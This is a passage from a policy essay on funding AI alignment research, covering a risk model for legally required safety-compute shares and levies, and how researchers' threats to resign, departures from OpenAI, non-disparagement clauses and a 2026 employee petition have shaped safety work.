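Knowledge then reduces the danger in every later month:

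danger per month = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

The term h is the monthly risk of operating a model at a given level of capability, and k is the risk of moving to a more capable one. Each time S rises by about 0.69, the danger halves. Slower development exposes the world to h for longer but gives researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive.

At full speed, the model gives a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning people permanently lose control of AI. Gan then moves compute from customers to safety, while capability research keeps 50% of the compute throughout. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

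| Policy | Safety's share | Customers' share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant minimum | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Minimum that changes once | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Minimum that changes in twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

All three policies that add safety compute leave customers equally worse off, but the ones that concentrate the research early reduce risk more. Early knowledge lowers all later risk, and customers give up less because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. A law with a single change would achieve nearly as much as one with twelve stages.

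This result weakens the case for proposals that start with a low required share and raise it over time. The 25% share ptd proposes would apply in full only near the end of the period Gan studies, when little danger would remain for new knowledge to reduce. The AI Futures Project would also begin with a low share, but for a practical reason, which is to test the rules before more depends on them.

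The AI Futures Project also thinks that time is most valuable late on, when smarter AI can help with alignment. In Gan's model, saving compute for later could be better only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period, relative to what customers get. Nobody knows whether it will, so a law could set a high early minimum and require a review once researchers have evidence of how much AI is helping them.

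### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Taking compute from customers gives them less service now, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point when that research no longer needs its chips. In Gan's model, which loss is smaller depends largely on what happens to those chips afterwards.

If customers could use more than 63.5% of the company's compute once the frontier is finished, the compute for extra safety research should come from their current share. They would lose more from a delay in finishing than from giving up some compute now. Below 63.5%, some of the compute should come from capability research too. Gan considers one case in which all the freed chips can serve customers, whose share rises to 95%, and another in which the chips are unsuitable and the share stays at 45%.

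The threshold depends on how the company already divides its compute. If capability research takes more than 64%, cutting it by one percentage point causes less delay, so it becomes the better source regardless of how much compute customers can use later. This may already be true at Anthropic. According to its filing, at least 73% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64%.

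A law that set only a safety minimum would let the company choose where to take the compute from. Managers under product pressure might take it from whichever team complained least, perhaps one doing exploratory research with no launch date. The AI Futures Project's second minimum, for customers, would force most of the cut to come from capability research.

### What the 51% depends on

The fall from 75% to 51% follows from certain judgements about AI risk and is not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project. When Gan started from 25% instead, the same kind of policy lowered the risk to 14%.

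Gan also makes an assumption about how useful safety research is, setting σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. This is another figure based on the AI Futures Project's example. Anyone who expects alignment research to achieve little should expect much less from a minimum share.

In Gan's baseline, knowledge also keeps its full value as AI models become more capable. Long-horizon research tries to produce such lasting knowledge, but most pre-release testing has to be redone for each new model. If a company filled its quota with these tests, the benefit would be smaller than in Gan's figures. Gan's model has a single category for safety, so it cannot be used to estimate how much smaller.

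Gan also assumes that a regulator can observe and enforce the shares, that the danger ends after the 18 months, and that rivals' only effect is to limit any delay to 12 months.

### Relabelling and waste

A company could meet a minimum for safety research by relabeling work it already does. The AI Futures Project proposes a publication rule to discourage this. It would also start the minimum at 5%, partly because little would be lost if companies spent the whole 5% on capabilities.

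If companies have to publish their safety research, they might keep their newest code and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less relevant to frontier models. The proposal therefore lets researchers ask auditors, case by case, for permission to withhold details.

Publication also does not stop a company from meeting the minimum with near-term safety work. The overhead of the monitoring system that Constantin reported on could count towards a legal minimum as easily as towards OpenAI's 2023 pledge. Lawmakers could prevent this by excluding monitoring and product safeguards, and by reserving part of the minimum for research that no planned release depends on.

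Mandatory spending may also be wasteful. By Gan's formula, raising safety's share from 5% to 25% uses five times the compute but speeds up learning by only 62%. If nine-tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, the gain would be 12%. There may be too few researchers to use that much compute. In the third quarter of 2026, 25% of Anthropic's compute would have cost about $2.5 billion, more than 15 times Resolution's entire grant.

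The AI Futures Project would let companies donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits instead, which should reduce the waste. Raising the minimum gradually would also give universities and companies time to train people.

Legal minimums for safety research may be premature, because nobody yet knows which safety research works. Gan tested fixed minimums under 13 assumptions about this. In the ten cases where safety research did not also improve capabilities, a rule chosen in advance came within 0.3 percentage points of the best comparable rule chosen with full knowledge. Where safety research did improve capabilities, the gap reached 5.9 points in the main case, because the regulator could have required more of it. These results are a reason to review the minimum regularly, but only a weak reason to have none.

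### Rivals, and minimums that become maximums

Companies will object that a legal minimum for safety research helps competitors who do not face one. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. This suggests the US could cap capability research for a while, but not indefinitely.

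The objection is weaker against a modest safety minimum. If the compute comes out of customers' share, capability research need not slow down at all in Gan's model. In practice, the company would lose some revenue and so could buy fewer chips later. A 5% minimum might therefore set it back slightly each year, and lawmakers would have to weigh that against the value of the research.

Smaller developers complain instead that an audit costs them nearly as much as it costs a large company, whereas a requirement set as a percentage scales with company size. The EU code already allows simplified compliance for small firms, and a minimum requirement could apply only above a certain amount of compute.

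A legal minimum can also reduce safety research if companies treat it as sufficient. Suppose three companies of equal size give safety 3%, 6% and 12% of their compute, and a law then requires 5%. If the first company raises its share to 5% and the other two cut theirs to 5%, the average falls from 7% to 5%.

Lawmakers could forbid companies from cutting the share of their resources that goes to safety research, but managers who expected such a rule would avoid raising that share. Publishing every company's verified share is probably a better safeguard. A company that cut its share from 12% to 5% would then have to explain the change to its researchers and to anyone it hoped to hire.

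### A levy for research elsewhere

A levy avoids the argument over what counts as safety research inside a company, because the government collects the money and someone else decides how to spend it. The idea is still largely undeveloped. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research.

A 1% levy on compute spending would have raised about $100 million from Anthropic alone in the third quarter of 2026, and would raise more as the company's spending grew. Company managers could not reassign researchers funded by the levy, and the money would increase total funding for safety research except where companies cut their own safety work in response.

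But a tax would not give those researchers access to frontier models. The government would also need a body able to choose good projects, and legislators could use any budget to divert the revenue to something more popular.

A law could combine the levy with a requirement that each large developer use a minimum share of its compute, say 5%, for published safety research, with part of that reserved for long-horizon alignment. A developer that fell short could have to pay outside alignment researchers the market price of the missing compute, as it would under an enforceable pledge.

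## What researchers can win by threatening to leave or speak out

As of December 2026, no law requires AI companies to reserve chips or staff for long-horizon alignment research. Researchers have some informal protection, because managers who need them may avoid decisions that would make them quit or complain publicly. Staff pressure has changed important decisions at Google and OpenAI, but there is no public evidence that it has won a long-horizon alignment team more chips.

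### When a threat to leave is credible

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by speaking up, which he called voice. Managers usually take complaints more seriously when the person complaining might leave.

Belfield (2020) argues in *Activism by the AI Community* that AI researchers' bargaining power depends on how much they can harm a company by refusing to agree and how well they can bear their own losses. Researchers are in a strong position if they are hard to replace, have offers from rivals, and would bring the company bad publicity by leaving. Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, said that because researchers are scarce, they "individually have a lot of power".

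Suppose ten alignment researchers say they will all join a rival unless they get chips that would be worth $50 million to the company's products. Losing all ten would cost the company $80 million in recruitment, lost work and reputation.

| Outcome | Value to each researcher | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and gets the chips | $6 million | $50 million |
| Joins the rival | $5 million | $80 million if all ten go |
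| Stays without the chips | $4 million | Nothing |

The threat is credible because each researcher would rather leave than stay without the chips. Managers who believe the threat should provide the chips, since that saves them $30 million. But if leaving also meant giving up $2 million in shares, joining the rival would be worth only $3 million, and managers could safely refuse. They could also refuse if they expected only six of the ten to leave, because losing six would cost $48 million, slightly less than the chips.

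Managers could also respond more cheaply by raising each researcher's pay by $1.5 million, for a total of $15 million. Staying without the chips would then be worth $5.5 million to each researcher, more than the rival's offer. The company would keep its staff, but the research would still lack compute. Researchers can win chips instead of pay only if they care so much about the work that buying them off would be very expensive.

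### One contract or a budget every quarter

Staff have had the most success against single, visible decisions. Belfield reports that 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 opposing Project Maven, the company's AI work for the US Department of Defense. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract. By August, employees were fighting Google's secret plan for a censored search engine in China. Two of them complained that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

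Researchers would find it even harder to secure compute by threatening to leave or speak out. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, so researchers there might have had to win the same argument four times a year. A refused request for chips also rarely causes a public scandal.

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, suggests that AI workers' resistance has weakened in recent years. Still, in February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military and surveillance uses of AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). There has been no comparable public campaign over research budgets.

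### The departures that led to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice-president of safety and policy, left in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. According to *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025), both criticised Altman's leadership after they left.

It is unclear whether alignment research at OpenAI lost or gained resources as a result, because OpenAI published no figures for the years before and after. The departures did create a large new source of funding for safety research, since Anthropic probably used more than $20 million of compute on it in one week of July 2026. They also created a competitor to OpenAI, and the two companies now press each other to release better models, which makes long-term research harder to protect at both.

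### The letter that nearly everyone signed

OpenAI's staff made a much stronger threat in November 2023, after the board fired Altman. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed their decision.

The staff's threat to quit was credible because Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted to move there, and the chief executive of Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. Since 97% of the staff had signed the threat to quit, the directors could not count on enough people staying. The directors were at first prepared to find out whether employees would really leave, but Altman was back within days.

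The employees also had money at stake. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the sale was back on track once Altman returned, and that investors were expected to buy up to $1 billion of stock, or possibly more. The sale does not prove that employees signed the letter for the money. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI, and many who signed may have feared that the company would collapse.

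The staff got their chief executive back, but long-term research seems to have suffered. Most of Kahn's sources said Superalignment's access to chips got worse after the crisis.

### How Superalignment lost its advocate

Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, then apologised and signed the staff letter. He lost his seat on the board and never returned to work at OpenAI, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Some news reports said he was still helping to lead Superalignment remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work and played no part in directing it.

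The team therefore went about six months without its only effective advocate for compute. Sutskever's influence came from being a co-founder and chief scientist, so Leike could not simply inherit it. If most of Kahn's sources are right, the team's resources shrank once Sutskever could no longer argue for them.

### The 2024 resignations

Leike tried to change OpenAI from the inside before he left. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", Goldman and Kahn reported.

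Others followed over the next few months. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to 16. Kokotajlo said nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". If the 14 or so who left had threatened to resign together, they might have won concessions, because managers would have had to consider losing all of them at once.

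The resignations did not bring the research more resources, but they did attract attention from politicians. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in the same month that Leike left, though some of the remaining researchers moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, according to Kokotajlo. In a July letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, the senators who asked about the compute pledge also asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent bans on criticism.

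OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which worked on policy, in late 2024. Miles Brundage, who led work on preparing for AGI, left that October to continue it with fewer constraints, Fortune (2024) reported. Rosie Campbell left too. She testified that team members could look for other posts in the company, but that she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, according to Piedmont Exedra.

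### Leike's move to Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic soon after resigning and continued working on alignment there. Two other researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, also moved to Anthropic. All three signed a staff petition in July 2026 as Anthropic employees, according to a list of signatories that *Pacing the Frontier*, by the pseudonymous akrolsmir (2026), reproduces from the petition's website.

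Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic probably did more to sustain his research than another year of refused requests for compute would have. Neither company has published figures showing whether he got more compute. Even if he did, his move left OpenAI with fewer people to work on aligning its future models.

### Why former employees stayed quiet

Kahn reports that OpenAI made departing staff sign an agreement not to criticise the company. If they broke it or acknowledged that the clause existed, OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned. Those who refused to sign would also lose their shares. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress who wrote to Altman about the agreements in 2024, noted that the restriction lasted for life.

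After Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had been unaware of the provision. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and was already changing its paperwork. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov later accused him in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew. By then Markov was working for Anthropic, a competitor.

A clause that lets a company take back shares from researchers who criticize it can discourage criticism even if the company never uses it. If a researcher has $2 million in shares and a 10% chance of losing them over one critical post, the expected cost of that post is $200,000.

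Confidentiality rules are harder to abolish, because AI companies have real secrets to protect. But the same rules can hide how many chips a safety team requested and received, which outsiders need to know to judge a complaint about compute. Publication rules can also keep researchers quiet. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

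### The right to warn, and what the law protects

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, June 2024) asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support open discussion of them. It also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Finally, it asked companies not to punish people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

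Four of the 13 signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. In written testimony to the US Senate that September, William Saunders, who signed after leaving the company, said he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself (Saunders, 2024).

The signatories objected that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing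 or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude many long-horizon researchers.

The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the act.

Neither law would clearly have helped a member of Superalignment. Refusing a request for chips is normally legal, and researchers would struggle to show that the refusal created a specific danger. They would have a better case in California if the company had promised the chips in its published safety framework, because failing to follow that framework can violate SB 53.

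### The 2026 petition

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, AI company employees published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,300 a week later (Congressman Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

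Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* relays a launch-day count suggesting that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the open letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operations. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

The petition had about a hundred times as many signatories as the 2024 letter, but it hardly challenged their employers. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and their companies endorsed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. They also did not ask for more alignment research or threaten to leave. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have worried about their careers.

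They appealed to the government because a company that slows down alone would fall behind its rivals, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. A larger alignment budget does not depend on rivals in the same way, and Mowshowitz argues that AI companies would each benefit from moving resources to alignment and safety. The 546 Anthropic employees in the launch-day count could have asked their chief executive to raise safety's share of research compute from 6% to 10%, which he could do without an international agreement.

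It is unclear whether the petition led to new alignment research. OpenAI moved resources towards safety in August, but the Hugging Face break-in is a more likely reason.

### What happens to those who stay

Researchers who leave reduce the leverage of those who stay. After 14 of OpenAI's 30 or so AGI safety staff had left, the 16 or so who remained could threaten to take only about half as many people with them. Those most willing to object had probably left first. Kokotajlo warned that which views count as reasonable inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives, so each departure may also make the remaining critics seem less reasonable.

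Leaving can make it easier to speak out. Fortune reported that former OpenAI employees joined an open letter in April 2025 opposing the company's plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI dropped the plan the next month, though pressure from the attorneys general probably mattered more than the letter.

Employees who own shares may favor growth over research when the two conflict. At the price in Anthropic's November 2026 offering, 50,000 shares were worth $4.15 million, so a 10% fall would cost their owner $415,000. If managers argued that moving chips to alignment research would lower the share price, that employee would have a personal reason to oppose the move. This matters particularly at Anthropic, where employees can vote on some of the directors the trust chooses.

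Wealth can also make people more independent. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees would soon be worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Someone who has already sold $10 million of shares can more easily afford to resign or criticise the company.

### Whether AI makes researchers easier to replace

There is little direct evidence yet on how AI that does research affects researchers' bargaining power. Anthropic's models write most of the code the company adds to its own software, and Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. But these figures do not show how much the company would lose if particular researchers left.

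Tadepalli's model of AI progress, which raises labour to the power 0.55, gives a rough estimate of how much resignations would slow a company's research. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers quit and its compute stayed the same, progress would slow by about 12%. If AI agents also did the work of 300 people and could carry on without the 20 who left, progress would slow by less than 3%, and managers would have much less reason to give in to a threat. But if each researcher directed agents that did the work of three people, and nobody else could direct them, the company would lose the equivalent of 80 people and progress would again slow by about 12%.

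Alignment researchers may keep their leverage longer than most other researchers. AI agents can run experiments that people designed, but a company still needs someone it trusts to judge whether the agents are aligned. A well-known researcher's resignation would also damage the company's reputation, no matter how much of the work agents could take over.

Researchers could use the leverage they have now to win terms that last after they leave. Before accepting a job, someone with several offers could ask for a written guarantee of minimum compute for the whole programme, and for the right to tell the public if the company failed to provide it. A company would find it harder to refuse ten recruits who asked for the same clause than to refuse one.
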